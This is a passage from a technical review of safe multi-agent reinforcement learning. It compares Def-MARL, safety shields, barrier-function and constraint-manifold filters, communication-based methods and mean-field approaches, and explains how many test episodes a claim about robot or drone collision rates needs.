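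If the limit is zero, the cost can never be below it, so a multiplier can never fall. If the cost stays at 2 per episode and the step size is 0.01, the multiplier grows by 0.02 per update and reaches 200 after 10,000 updates. At that point, one unsafe episode pushes the policy 200 times as hard as it would at a multiplier of 1.

The epigraph form subtracts z from the task cost and doesn't multiply anything by it, so the gradient of J − z with respect to the policy is the same whether z is 5 or 500. A larger z only makes G more likely to be the larger term, in which case the update reduces the worst violation instead of the task cost.

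### How each agent finds its own bound

Def-MARL trains one policy for all values of z, the bound on task cost, by giving z to the network as an input. Training starts each episode with a random state and a random z, then subtracts each step's task cost from z. If z is 5 and the first step has a task cost of 1, the bound for the rest of the episode is 4. The updates use PPO, with a shared critic for the task cost and a separate estimate of each agent's worst future violation.

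Once deployed, each agent uses its own violation estimate to search for the smallest zᵢ at which its policy would keep it safe. The search is fast because zᵢ is a single number. The agents then share their results and all use the largest. If three robots find 4, 7 and 5, all three use 7, the value required by the robot in the most danger. Zhang and colleagues prove that this gives the same answer as a central calculation, provided different values of z lead to different task costs. No agent needs the shared critic or a model of how the robots move.

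In most of the experiments, the agents skipped the exchange and each used its own zᵢ. This made little difference on six tasks with three agents, where 96.9% to 99.0% of agents stayed safe for the whole episode with the exchange and 97.9% to 99.0% without it.

If a robot can no longer avoid a violation, no value of z meets the condition. A sensible fallback is the largest z used in training, since the policy then acts mainly to keep the violation small.

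The violation estimates contain errors, so Zhang and colleagues require each estimate to be below 0 by a buffer ξ. The table shows the buffer's effect in a task where three agents must form a line.

| Buffer ξ | Agents that stay safe | Task cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4% | 0.102 |
| 0.2 | 96.5% | 0.108 |
| 0.4 | 98.6% | 0.117 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.127 |

The largest buffer eliminated the observed violations but raised the task cost by about a quarter. The main experiments used 0.4.

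### Def-MARL in simulation and on real drones

Zhang and colleagues tested Def-MARL on eight simulated tasks. In six of them, agents moved around obstacles to reach goals or form patterns. In the other two, agents controlled the joints of one or two half-cheetahs running behind a moving wall. They trained each method three times and tested every trained policy from 32 starting states.

One baseline, InforMARL, subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward. A small penalty led to frequent violations, and a large one led to poor task performance. MAPPO-Lagrangian showed the same pattern when its multiplier started at 1 or 5. Def-MARL was about as safe as the most cautious baselines and performed the tasks much better, using the same settings on every task.

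However, the step size in MAPPO-Lagrangian's official code is only 10⁻⁷, so the multiplier barely moved in those two versions and worked much like a fixed penalty. Only the third version, with a step size of 0.003, properly tested an adjustable multiplier. Its training was less stable than Def-MARL's, and it performed worst of all on the six obstacle tasks.

The safety rate counts agents rather than episodes. If 98% of agents stay safe and violations are independent, a team of three has at least one violation in about 6% of episodes. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with eight agents and ran it with 512. Even with a safety rate of 99.5%, two or three agents became unsafe in a typical run.

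They also flew small quadcopter drones called Crazyflies. In one task, three drones had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover three goals. In the other, two drones had to keep a moving target in view without entering a zone around it. The baselines used model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead with a model of the drones, carries out the first step and then plans again. They ran each method 16 times per task.

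| Method | Corridor: successful runs | Target: safe runs | Target: steps without a view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Def-MARL | 100% | 100% | 85.5 |
| One central planner | 0% | 100% | 206 |
| A planner on each drone | 62.5% | 43.75% | 251 |

The central planner failed in the corridor because it sent only the nearest drone toward the goals. When the researchers assigned each drone a goal in advance, the central planner succeeded in 87.5% of runs. The drones with separate planners had assigned goals from the start, but each planner calculated as if the other drones would keep their current speed and direction. As a result, the drones sometimes entered one another's safety radius, although they never touched.

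Def-MARL's drones learned to go through the corridor one at a time, and they succeeded in all nine runs with seven drones. These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of a low failure rate, because a system that fails 17% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding 16 times in a row. Def-MARL also doesn't account for noise, disturbances or communication delays, and its guarantee holds only if training finds the optimal policy and values.

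### One central shield or several smaller ones

An action filter checks each action the policy proposes before the agent carries it out, and replaces the action if it is unsafe. It does not change the policy itself. The oldest kind of filter in this field is the shield. Engineers usually build it before training begins, using a simplified model of the environment and a list of forbidden situations.

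Suppose two robots reach opposite ends of the aisle at the same time. A central shield receives both proposed actions and intervenes only if both robots propose to enter. If each robot has its own shield and the shields can't communicate, every combination of actions they allow has to be safe. If robot 1's shield allows it to enter, robot 2's shield has to make it wait, even when robot 1 isn't going to enter. The shields can let the robots take turns on a fixed schedule, but they can't adjust the turns to what the robots propose. Li and Azizan mention an algorithm by Melcer and colleagues that splits a central shield into separate ones.

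Central shields become unmanageable as the team grows. If each robot can be in 20 places, two robots have 400 combinations of positions, but ten have about ten trillion. One compromise is to give each aisle its own shield, which coordinates only the robots in or near it. Neighbouring shields then need rules for handing robots over, since a robot can't safely leave one aisle if the junction ahead is full.

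Zhang and colleagues say that building a valid shield takes expert knowledge and is even harder for multi-agent systems than for single agents. They add that methods for building shields automatically scale poorly to larger problems.

### Barrier functions and the smallest correction

A shield typically works with a finite list of situations. For robots that move continuously, engineers often use a control barrier function b(x) instead. It is at least 0 in the states that the filter is meant to keep the robots in, and negative outside them. The filter requires

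rate of change of b ≥ −k · b

where k is a positive constant. The margin b may shrink quickly while it is large, must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, and can't shrink at all once it reaches 0. Among the actions that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the proposal. If it measures closeness by squared distance and the condition is linear in the actions, this is a quadratic program, which standard software can solve.

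Take two robots that approach each other on a line, control their speeds directly and must stay at least 0.5 metres apart. The margin is b = gap − 0.5, and the gap shrinks at the rate v₁ + v₂. With k = 1 per second, the condition becomes

v₁ + v₂ ≤ gap − 0.5

Suppose robot 1 proposes a speed of 1.5 metres per second and robot 2 proposes 1. At a gap of 2 metres, their combined speed may be at most 1.5, so it has to fall by 1. Reducing each robot's speed by 0.5 minimises the sum of the squared changes.

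| Gap (m) | Highest combined speed | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

At 3.5 metres the filter changes nothing. At 0.5 metres, robot 2 has to reverse because robot 1 is still trying to go faster.

This calculation requires both proposals. If each robot runs its own filter, one safe rule limits each to half of the permitted speed. At a gap of 2 metres, each may then drive at no more than 0.75. This is needlessly slow if robot 2 is standing still, because robot 1 could then safely drive at 1.5.

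Real robots can't change speed instantly, so their barrier function has to include stopping distance. Otherwise, the filter may let them go too fast to brake in time.

### Learned barrier functions on graphs

Finding a suitable b by hand is difficult for complicated robots or crowded spaces. GCBF+ and DGPPO, two methods from 2025, learn it with a graph neural network whose graph links each agent to nearby agents and obstacles. Training generally pushes the output of such a network above 0 in safe states and below 0 in unsafe ones, and penalises violations of the barrier condition on recorded movements. Every agent can use the same network, however many neighbours it has.

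The trained network satisfies the condition only approximately, and may not satisfy it at all in situations the training data didn't cover. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* that such methods generally lack formal safety guarantees. In their experiments, the learned baselines, including DGPPO, were not reliably safe early in training.

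### Restricting actions to a constraint manifold

Guo and colleagues combine a learned planner with a fixed filter. They train the planner with a version of MAPPO, and every eight steps it gives each agent a nearby point to aim for. A simple controller proposes actions that lead towards that point, and the filter corrects them.

For each nearby agent or obstacle, the filter tracks a slack variable μ, which equals the remaining safety margin. The combinations of state and slack that satisfy this equality form a surface called the constraint manifold. The agent is safe as long as the system stays on this surface and μ doesn't become negative. The filter therefore keeps only the part of the proposed action that moves the system along the surface, cancels the effect of other agents' movement, and adds a small correction for numerical errors.

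In the example of two robots on a line, if the filter uses the closest point on the permitted directions, robot 1's speed becomes

v₁ = (A² · p₁ − v₂) / (1 + A²)

where p₁ is the proposed speed and A is a number that grows with the slack and is 0 when none is left. With p₁ = 1.5 and v₂ = 1, robot 1 drives at 1.25 if A is 3 and at 0.25 if A is 1. If A is 0, it reverses at 1, exactly as fast as its partner approaches. Unlike the barrier filter, this formula changes even safe proposals a little. If robot 2 stands still and A is 3, robot 1 drives at 1.35 instead of 1.5.

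The filter is faster than a barrier filter because it evaluates a formula instead of solving a quadratic program at every step. Guo and colleagues estimate that, on the same hardware, 200,000 training iterations take 9.4 hours with their filter and 136.8 hours with a barrier filter.

The proof that agents starting on their manifolds stay safe holds only in continuous time and under several assumptions. One is that each agent observes its neighbours' positions and velocities. That information doesn't seem to be enough when the required distance depends on how fast two agents approach each other, because the change in the margin then also depends on the neighbour's acceleration, which the neighbour is choosing at that same moment.

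The filter's stopping distance can also be too short. For two agents, the filter divides the square of their closing speed by twice their combined maximum deceleration. If both drive towards each other at 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, this correctly gives 4²/(2 · 4) = 2 metres. If one drives at 4 metres per second and the other stands still, the formula again gives 2 metres because the closing speed is the same. But the moving robot needs 4 metres to stop, so the other would have to back away, which a robot that has broken down in an aisle can't do.

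### What each filter needs, and what happens when nothing is safe

| Filter | What it requires | Who computes the correction | If no safe action exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central shield | A model of the whole team, plus all positions and proposals | One controller | A correct shield never lets the team reach such a state |
| Several shields | A model of each area or robot, and rules for their neighbours | A controller for each area, or each robot | The same, if the rules fit together |
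| Barrier function | How actions change the margin, and the neighbours' movements | One controller or each robot | The quadratic program has no solution, so the robot needs a fallback |
| Learned graph barrier | Training data, and observations of neighbours | Each agent | No guaranteed response |
| Constraint manifold | Equations of motion, and neighbours' positions and velocities | Each agent | A compromise that may violate some constraints |

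A shield guarantees safety only if the model is accurate and the team starts in a state from which it can stay safe. The usual fallback for a barrier filter is to brake as hard as possible. Without a fallback, a robot may stop working. In the drone experiments, once drones entered one another's safety radius, the separate planners could find no valid plan and the drones never reached their goals.

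With the constraint manifold, the problem arises when an agent is at the limit of more constraints than it has directions to move in. An agent on a flat floor can satisfy two such constraints at once. If three neighbours close in, the filter can no longer satisfy every constraint exactly, so it computes the closest compromise. Guo and colleagues list this among the causes of the remaining violations, which affected fewer than 2% of agents. The other causes are that the simulation runs in discrete steps, that the filter accounts for only the three nearest agents or obstacles, and that agents have to estimate their neighbours' movements.

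### Teams that are safe but stuck

If both robots on the line propose 1 metre per second, the barrier filter always slows them equally. From a gap of 2 metres, they are 51 centimetres apart after five seconds and almost motionless. They never collide, but neither delivers its load. A central filter does not prevent this deadlock, because the smallest correction slows both robots equally.

Giving one robot priority resolves it. Suppose the filter weights changes to robot 1's speed four times as heavily as changes to robot 2's. At a gap of 0.5 metres, it then lowers robot 1's speed by 0.4 and robot 2's by 1.6, so robot 1 drives forward at 0.6 while robot 2 backs out at the same speed. This works only if robot 2 has free space behind it.

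Guo and colleagues tested how common the problem can be on six simulated tasks with three agents each. They ran their simple controller without the filter, then with the filter, and finally with both the filter and the learned planner. An agent counts as unfinished if it stayed safe but didn't reach its goal. All figures are percentages of agents.

| Task | Unsafe, no filter | Unsafe, filter | Unfinished, no filter | Unfinished, filter | Unfinished, filter and planner |
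|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover any goals | 67.8 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 48.4 | 12.5 |
| Reach assigned goals | 37.6 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 27.8 | 27.7 |
| Form a line | 66.7 | 3.1 | 0.2 | 48.7 | 14.0 |
| Steered vehicles | 39.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 42.5 | 33.9 |
| Simplified drones | 25.6 | 0.4 | 34.4 | 56.7 | 6.1 |
| Realistic drones | 25.8 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.7 |

The filter prevented nearly all violations, but on four tasks more than 40% of agents did not finish when using it. For the steered vehicles, fewer agents reached their goals with the filter than without it (54.7% against 59.2%), although far more stayed safe. Some of the agents that did not finish may have been slow rather than deadlocked, since episodes lasted only 128 or 256 steps.

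The learned planner helped most on the task where agents could divide the goals among themselves and on the simplified drones. It made almost no difference on the task of reaching assigned goals. The steered vehicles also had assigned goals, but the planner reduced the share that did not finish from 42.5% to 33.9%. The whole method suits only tasks in which agents should keep apart. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it is less suitable for tasks that involve contact, such as moving objects. These would include jointly pushing a package.

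Def-MARL and MADAC are less prone to this kind of deadlock because task performance is still part of what they optimize. A policy that waits forever performs poorly on the task, so training can instead produce a policy in which agents take turns.

### Why a filtered policy may be unsafe on its own

A filter can keep a policy from learning safe behaviour. In the earlier aisle example, waiting was worth 4.79, while following the partner at once was worth 6.36 and caused a collision one time in four. Suppose a filter turns every attempt to follow into waiting. Both proposals are then worth 4.79, so following has an advantage of 0 and training does not push the policy to propose it less often. If the policy still proposes following half the time, switching off the filter leads to 0.125 collisions per visit on average.

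The policy may even become more dangerous during training. Following earns more reward in wider aisles, where the filter permits it, so training makes following more likely there, and the network may generalize this to the narrow aisle. The critic can't correct the mistake because the filter has kept collisions out of the data the critic learns from.

One remedy is to apply a small penalty whenever the filter changes a proposal. With a penalty of 0.1, proposing to follow is worth 4.69 and proposing to wait is still worth 4.79, so the policy gradually learns to wait. A penalty that is too large would make robots avoid any situation in which the filter might intervene, including useful work close to others.

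Guo and colleagues didn't test their trained planner with the filter switched off. Without it, their simple controller left between a quarter and two thirds of agents unsafe. The planner uses the same controller to reach its target points, so it would probably have many violations too. Def-MARL similarly depends on its search for z. If an engineer skipped the search and fixed z at a low value, the same trained network would favour task performance over safety.

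## Coordinating on safety with partial information and many agents

To prevent a collision, a robot often needs information it doesn't have. Suppose two robots approach a blind corner at 2 metres per second each, and each needs 1 metre to stop. They have to start braking at least 2 metres apart. If their sensors reach only 1.5 metres, they detect each other too late to stop from that speed, whatever policies they have learned. They must either drive more slowly or exchange messages.

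A central controller with access to every observation could avoid this, but it would have to choose among too many joint actions (9,765,625 for ten agents with five actions each). Most methods therefore let the agents choose their own actions and limit the information they exchange, which ranges from nothing during operation to several rounds of messages before every action.

### Agreeing on estimates during training

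Agents can exchange what they have learned during training and then act alone. *Decentralized Policy Gradient Descent Ascent for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Safe Dec-PG, which trains a network of agents without a central program. Each agent has its own reward, but the safety constraints depend on every agent's actions. According to *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, Safe Dec-PG assumes that the agents are alike, and their policies converge to a single common policy.

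A shared policy can be wasteful or unsafe if the agents differ. Suppose a loaded robot can safely drive at up to 1 metre per second and an empty one at up to 2. If the policy doesn't observe the load, the highest safe speed for both is 1, so the empty robot drives at half the speed it could. Averaging the two limits gives 1.5, which is too fast for the loaded robot.

The distributed primal-dual method, from 2024, lets each agent have a different policy. Neighbours average only their critics' weights and their multipliers, and each agent then adjusts its multiplier according to its own cost. Suppose three robots all have a multiplier of 0.6 and costs of 10, 20 and 60, and their average cost must not exceed 20. With a step size of 0.01, their multipliers become 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0, which average 0.7. A central program would also get 0.7 from the average cost of 30, but with this method no robot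 needs to know that average.

The paper proves that the multipliers converge to a common value if the learning rates shrink suitably and the network keeps mixing the agents' values. The averaging weights must also give each agent's value the same total weight. Suppose the third robot's message is lost, but that robot still receives the other two messages. The first two robots then each compute an average of 0.55, and the third computes 0.7. The team's average is now 0.6 instead of 0.7, so training penalizes cost too weakly.

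Agreeing on a multiplier doesn't remove the duality gap. The method also doesn't solve the problem of partial information, because every agent must observe the full state and everyone's actions. The experiment simulated a market in which five firms chose how much to produce, with a limit on a cost tied to the market price. One firm's own cost was always 0, so it could detect a violation only through its neighbours' multipliers. The five multipliers converged and the average violation stayed near zero, but the test involved no physical danger.

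In a large network, an agent can also leave distant agents out of its estimates if their influence weakens with distance. If the nearest robot in a row has an influence of 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on, ignoring all robots beyond the third omits 1/8 of the total influence. But in a queue where every robot brakes as hard as the one ahead, a sudden stop at the front affects the tenth robot as strongly as the second, and an estimate that covers only three robots would miss it.

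### Messages only when danger is near

Agents in Patel and Truong's Co2PO also communicate during operation, through a shared message board. Each agent uses its own observation to estimate the probability that it will incur a cost within the next eight steps. If this probability exceeds a threshold, the agent posts its position, its intention, a signal about yielding, and the probability. The threshold adjusts so that agents post about 5% of the time. Each agent reads up to three messages before acting. Training uses PPO's clipped objective with a multiplier on cost.

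The tests used a cost limit of 25.

| Task | Final reward | Final cost | Highest cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, 2 agents | 2018 | 15 | 133 |
| Half-cheetah, 6 agents | 1829 | 9 | 154 |
| Ant, 2 agents | 1330 | 14 | 133 |
| Ant, 4 agents | 1308 | 11 | 126 |
| Navigation, level 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Navigation, level 1 | 2.6 | 79 | 135 |
| Navigation, level 2 | 1.1 | 71 | 133 |

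On the four movement tasks, Co2PO met the limit and earned 4% to 28% more reward than MAPPO-Lagrangian. But MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost never rose above 4 on these tasks, even during training, while Co2PO's peaked at five to six times the limit. Patel and Truong acknowledge that such early violations may be unacceptable in some real systems. On the two harder navigation tasks, every method, including Co2PO, stayed far above the limit.

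When the researchers increased communication by making every agent post at every step, the highest reward within the cost limit fell from 2054 to 1915 on the two-agent half-cheetah and from 1468 to 1284 on the four-agent ant.

The largest team had six agents, all controlling joints of the same robot, and Patel and Truong say they have not tested how the method scales. One likely difficulty is how each agent chooses which three messages to read. It picks the messages whose state summaries, treated as vectors, point in the direction most similar to its own, regardless of the vectors' length. If the summaries were plain map coordinates, a robot at (1, 1) would prefer a message from (10, 10) to one from (1, 0), although the second robot is much closer. In a team of four, each agent has only three teammates, so it reads all their messages.

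### Sharing intended actions

*DeCOM* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) splits each agent's policy into two parts. A base policy proposes an action and sends it to the agent's neighbours. A second policy then corrects the action using the neighbours' proposals. Training adjusts the base policy to increase reward, and the second policy to reduce whichever cost is furthest above its limit.

For example, if two robots propose speeds of 1.5 and 1 metres per second and their combined speed may be at most 2, each could slow down by 0.25. But each robot receives only the other's proposal, not its correction. They still exceed the limit if each leaves the whole reduction of 0.5 to the other, and they drive slower than necessary, at a combined 1.5, if each makes the whole reduction itself. They have to learn corrections that add up to 0.5, and unlike a verified action filter, learned corrections don't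 guarantee that the robots stay within the limit.

In a small task with four agents and three unsafe regions, DeCOM met all three cost limits whether or not the agents shared proposals, probably because an agent can avoid a fixed region using its own observation. Sharing proposals made more difference in a simulation of 500 ride-hailing vehicles, based on about a million real orders from Chengdu. The costs in that simulation were the mismatch between vehicles and orders across the city and the inequality of drivers' incomes.

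| Method | Revenue | Mismatch (limit 90) | Inequality (limit 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 18,945 | 100.3 | 74.6 |
| DeCOM, correction uses only the agent's observation | 19,005 | 97.3 | 70.4 |
| DeCOM, correction also uses the agent's own proposal | 18,668 | 105.6 | 89.6 |
| DeCOM with shared proposals | 19,287 | 89.1 | 63.0 |

Yang and colleagues write that the full method satisfied both constraints, but its average inequality was 63.0, above the limit of 60. It still did better than the other methods on both costs and on revenue.

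### Passing observations through a graph

SS-MARL, the method in *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (2025), lets neighbours exchange processed observations at every step. Its graph links each agent to its goal and to whatever lies within its sensor or communication range. A graph neural network turns the information on each link into a message and gives more weight to messages it has learned are important. After two rounds of this, an agent also has information from its neighbours' neighbours.

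The weighted sum of the messages has the same length whether an agent has two neighbours or ten, so the same network can run in a team of any size. Training uses a version of MACPO's constrained updates that handles several costs per agent.

In the main experiment, agents had to reach their goals while avoiding collisions. The researchers trained each method separately for three, six and nine agents. The table shows reward, collisions and the percentage of runs in which every agent reached its goal. The collision figures appear to be team totals. SS-MARL and MACPO had a limit of one expected collision per agent, so their team limits would be 3, 6 and 9.

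| Method | 3 agents | 6 agents | 9 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-MARL | 2606 / 2.1 / 100% | 4892 / 4.1 / 93% | 3622 / 7.0 / 3% |
| InforMARL | 2323 / 3.9 / 98% | 3477 / 11.7 / 52% | −3161 / 14.0 / 0% |
| MACPO | 1482 / 7.7 / 87% | −588 / 23.5 / 0% | −3832 / 38.2 / 0% |
| MAPPO | 1244 / 10.4 / 96% | 603 / 13.9 / 6% | −1689 / 38.1 / 0% |

On this reading, SS-MARL stayed within its limit at all three team sizes, although with nine agents the whole team almost never finished. MACPO exceeded its limit at every size, even though it had global information. SS-MARL used only short-range information, so its advantage may come from organizing that information better.

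The researchers also ran the policy trained with three agents, without further training, in teams of up to 96. They doubled the episodes to 200 steps so that agents had time to cross the larger area. Success stayed above 90%, and each agent had fewer than five collisions on average. These results show strong task performance but don't establish that safety held. The training limit of one collision per 100 steps corresponds to two in 200 steps, so an average just under five would be well over the limit.

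The area also grew in proportion to the number of agents, from a square with sides of 4 units for 3 agents to one with sides of about 22.6 units for 96. Each agent therefore had roughly as many others nearby as in training. The test provides little evidence about what would happen if a warehouse owner put 96 robots into a building designed for 30.

No vehicles collided in two hardware tests, one with three miniature vehicles and the other with six. A motion-capture system measured the vehicles' positions and supplied the graph, so the tests didn't show how well the method works with faulty sensors or unreliable radio links.

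### Choosing actions pair by pair

*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) presents CG-CMARL, a method that divides the team into pairs. One neural network estimates each pair's future reward and future collisions for every combination of the two agents' actions. The method derives actions from these estimates rather than optimizing a policy directly. The agents look for the joint action that maximizes the sum, over all pairs, of reward minus a multiplier times collisions. Because the network estimates reward and collisions separately, an operator can change the multiplier after training.

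The agents find the joint action by exchanging messages, a procedure called Max-Sum. Suppose robot 2 forms one pair with robot 1 and another with robot 3. Each pair's message gives the best value that pair can reach for each of robot 2's options. Say the first pair's values are 3 if robot 2 enters the aisle and 8 if it waits, and the second pair's are 6 and 2. Entering totals 9 and waiting totals 10, so robot 2 waits.

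This saves much computation. Ten agents with 25 actions each have about 95 trillion joint actions, but the agents form only 45 pairs with 625 action combinations each, so ten rounds of messages take about 280,000 operations. However, the result is certain to be the best joint action only if the links between agents form no loops. If every agent is paired with every other, three agents are enough to form a loop.

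In the experiment, agents spread out to cover an equal number of landmarks without overlapping. The table shows the results at a multiplier of 1, averaged over two training runs.

| Agents | Pairs | Overlapping pairs per step | Overlap rate per pair | Landmarks covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.0034 | 0.11% | 17.5% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.0103 | 0.17% | 26.8% |
| 6 | 15 | 0.0289 | 0.19% | 28.7% |
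| 10 | 45 | 0.0534 | 0.12% | 21.8% |

When the number of agents rose from three to ten, overlaps and the number of pairs both increased about fifteenfold. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues conclude that safety per pair hardly changed and that the apparent decline in safety comes from having more pairs. The total still matters to whoever runs the system, because every overlap is a potential accident.

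Smaller agents also helped keep the rate per pair down. The arena stayed the same size, so the researchers shrank the agents in teams of more than four. With ten agents, the radius was about 0.05 instead of 0.08. Two randomly placed agents of that size overlap only about 40% as often, so an unchanged rate per pair means that the agents avoided one another less well relative to chance.

The same multiplier can have very different effects in teams of different sizes. With three agents, lowering it from 1 to 0.2 raised coverage from 17.5% to 46.2% and barely changed the number of overlaps. With ten, it raised coverage only from 21.8% to 27.6% and doubled the overlaps to 0.107 per step. The training target was zero overlaps, which no setting achieved.

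CG-CMARL clearly outperformed the alternatives with three agents. The paper states that it also did so with ten agents, but the detailed results are less favourable to it. One version of MAPPO covered 17.4% of landmarks with 0.039 overlaps per step, while CG-CMARL covered at most 12.2% at any tested setting with so few overlaps. These averages come from only two runs and vary considerably.

There is no evidence that CG-CMARL stays safe in teams larger than those it trained with. All pairs in a team share one network, but the network's input includes the landmarks, so the input size changes with the team size and each team size needs its own training. The theory also assumes that agents don't affect one another's movements. In the simulation they pass through each other, which real robots can't do. A network that evaluates only pairs also can't fully represent a danger that depends on three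 agents at once, such as a load that falls if any two of its three carriers let go.

The paper's error bound has separate terms for the division into pairs and for imperfect message passing. Both are divided by 1 − γ, so at γ = 0.99 an error of 0.05 per step can add up to 5 in the estimated value.

### Late and missing messages

The two robots approach each other at the blind corner at a combined 4 metres per second. They must begin braking when they are 2 metres apart, so a warning sent at 3 metres has to arrive within 0.25 seconds. Methods that need several rounds of messages per action have less time for each round. If ten agents form 45 pairs and each pair exchanges messages in ten rounds, each step needs at least 450 exchanges. If each exchange has an independent 1% chance of being lost, about 99% of steps would involve at least one loss.

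When agents send messages only when they predict danger, silence may mean that the way is clear, that the sender failed to predict the danger, or that the message was lost. A regular signal from every agent would reveal a broken link but not a failed prediction.

Robots also need a safe way to act without messages. With sensors that reach 1.5 metres, each robot at the corner must be able to stop within 0.75 metres. A robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared can do this from a speed of about 1.7 metres per second. Slowing from 2 to 1.7 metres per second whenever the regular signal stops would therefore be enough, if the sensors react instantly.

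The experiments with Co2PO and DeCOM compared teams trained with communication to teams trained without it. This comparison doesn't show how a policy that has learned to rely on messages would behave if it lost them during operation.

### Replacing many agents with an average

With thousands of similar agents, it may be enough to know how many are in each situation rather than what each one is doing. *Mean-Field Approximation of Cooperative Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (CMARL)* (Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri, 2024) uses this idea to reduce the problem to one representative agent and the population's distribution. An agent's policy depends on its own state and on that distribution, for example the share of robots in each aisle.

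They prove that the loss in reward from this approximation is at most proportional to

(√|X| + √|U|) / √N

where N is the number of agents, |X| is the number of states each agent can be in and |U| is its number of actions. With 100 states and 25 actions, this is 1.5 for 100 agents and 0.15 for 10,000. Unlike most methods, this one becomes more accurate as the team grows, but halving the error takes four times as many agents.

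A policy that exactly meets a cost limit in an infinite population of agents may exceed it in a finite one. Mondal and colleagues therefore tighten the limit by a margin that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents. They prove that the resulting policy meets the original limit once N is large enough.

The proof requires the agents to be interchangeable and to respond only weakly to the population. At γ = 0.99, the second requirement limits the change in an agent's probability of choosing an action to about 2 percentage points, even if all the other agents move elsewhere. Robots that avoid crowded aisles would normally need to respond much more strongly. The approximation may still work for them, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

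The limit also applies only to the population's average cost. If 1,000 robots must keep their average at or below 0.01, ten of them can each have a cost of 1 as long as the rest have none, and all ten could be in the same aisle. The distribution doesn't identify individual robots, so if a state covers a whole aisle, the policy can't distinguish two robots at opposite ends from two that are about to collide.

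## Testing whether the trained system is safe and what safety costs in reward

A low average cost at the end of training is weak evidence that a team is safe. The average can hide a few very bad episodes, and the same method may produce a worse team the next time it runs. Someone who has to approve the warehouse robots, or choose between two ways of training them, needs a more thorough test.

### A test procedure

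1. Before testing, decide what counts as a violation, what rate is acceptable and how many episodes to run.
2. Freeze the policies and run them as they will operate, with any action filter switched on. In simulation, run them again with the filter off.
3. Record reward and cost separately, for each agent and for the team, and count how often the filter intervenes.
4. Report the worst episodes as well as the mean, and keep recordings of them.
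5. Count the violations that happened during training.
6. Repeat the training with several random seeds and report every run.
7. Test again with different starting states, team sizes and observations, and with one agent disabled.

When a single score combines task performance and safety, an unsafe team can be mistaken for a slow one. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) reports a training score that combines the task cost with a safety penalty. A total of 10 could mean a task cost of 10 with no collisions, or a task cost of 4 with collision penalties of 6. The paper therefore also reports the violation rate on separate test runs.

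A team average can hide one dangerous agent. A filter can also hide an unsafe policy, so *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) records filter interventions as well as violations.

### How many episodes a safety claim needs

If a team has a violation in a fraction p of episodes, the chance of n independent episodes without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest rate that n clean episodes still allow is the one that makes this chance 5%:

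p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

After 300 clean episodes, the rate could still be about 1%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, the tester needs 2,995 clean episodes. A plan can also allow for a few violations, at the price of a longer test:

| Violations allowed | Episodes for a claim of 1% | Episodes for a claim of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |

The tester has to choose a row in advance, because they would approve too many unsafe teams if they extended the test after each violation until the team passed.

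For the warehouse that accepts one collision in 73,000 episodes, the test would need about 219,000 episodes without a collision, which would take three years at 200 episodes a day. To support a claim this strong, the tester has to rely on simulation or on a proof about the action filter, and also has to check the simulator or the proof's assumptions.

The episodes must also be independent. Sixty one-minute pieces of the same hour of driving aren't independent episodes, and neither are the records of ten robots from the same episode.

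Choosing among many policies based on their test results also weakens the evidence that the chosen one is safe. Suppose an engineer trains 20 policies that each have a violation in 1% of episodes, and tests each on 300 episodes. The chance that at least one policy has no violations in its test is 63%. The chosen policy therefore needs to be tested again on new episodes.

Published tests are often much smaller. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), a single-agent study, evaluates three trained policies on 20 episodes each. Even if a policy had no violations in all 20 episodes, it could still have a violation rate of 14%. In this study, a policy counts as safe if its average cost is within the limit. This is easier to establish with few episodes, but it is weak evidence about rare accidents.

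### One policy or the whole training method

Thousands of test episodes with one trained team show how safe that team is, but measuring how reliably the training method produces safe teams requires many training runs. If one run in ten produces a dangerous team, three runs will all produce safe teams 73% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate that high at 95% confidence would take 29 runs that all produce safe teams.

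*CRAX* measured how much the uncertainty in average results shrinks with more random seeds. The uncertainty fell quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, so the benchmark uses ten, with 128 evaluation episodes. Those experiments have only one agent. Teams of agents may need more seeds, but many of the multi-agent studies use three.

With so few runs, the mean and standard deviation can be misleading. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, trained a simulated half-cheetah controlled by two agents that acted without exchanging messages. Over three runs, the mean cost was 64.4, far above the limit of 25, with a standard deviation of 103.8. Costs can't be negative, so two of the runs must have met the limit easily, with costs below 10, while the third had a cost of about 184.

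### Changing the conditions

The tester should make one change at a time, so that a rise in cost has only one possible explanation.

| Change | Example in the warehouse | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | Robots start close together or already moving | Whether any policy could have avoided the violation |
| Team size | More robots in the same building | Collisions per robot and in total |
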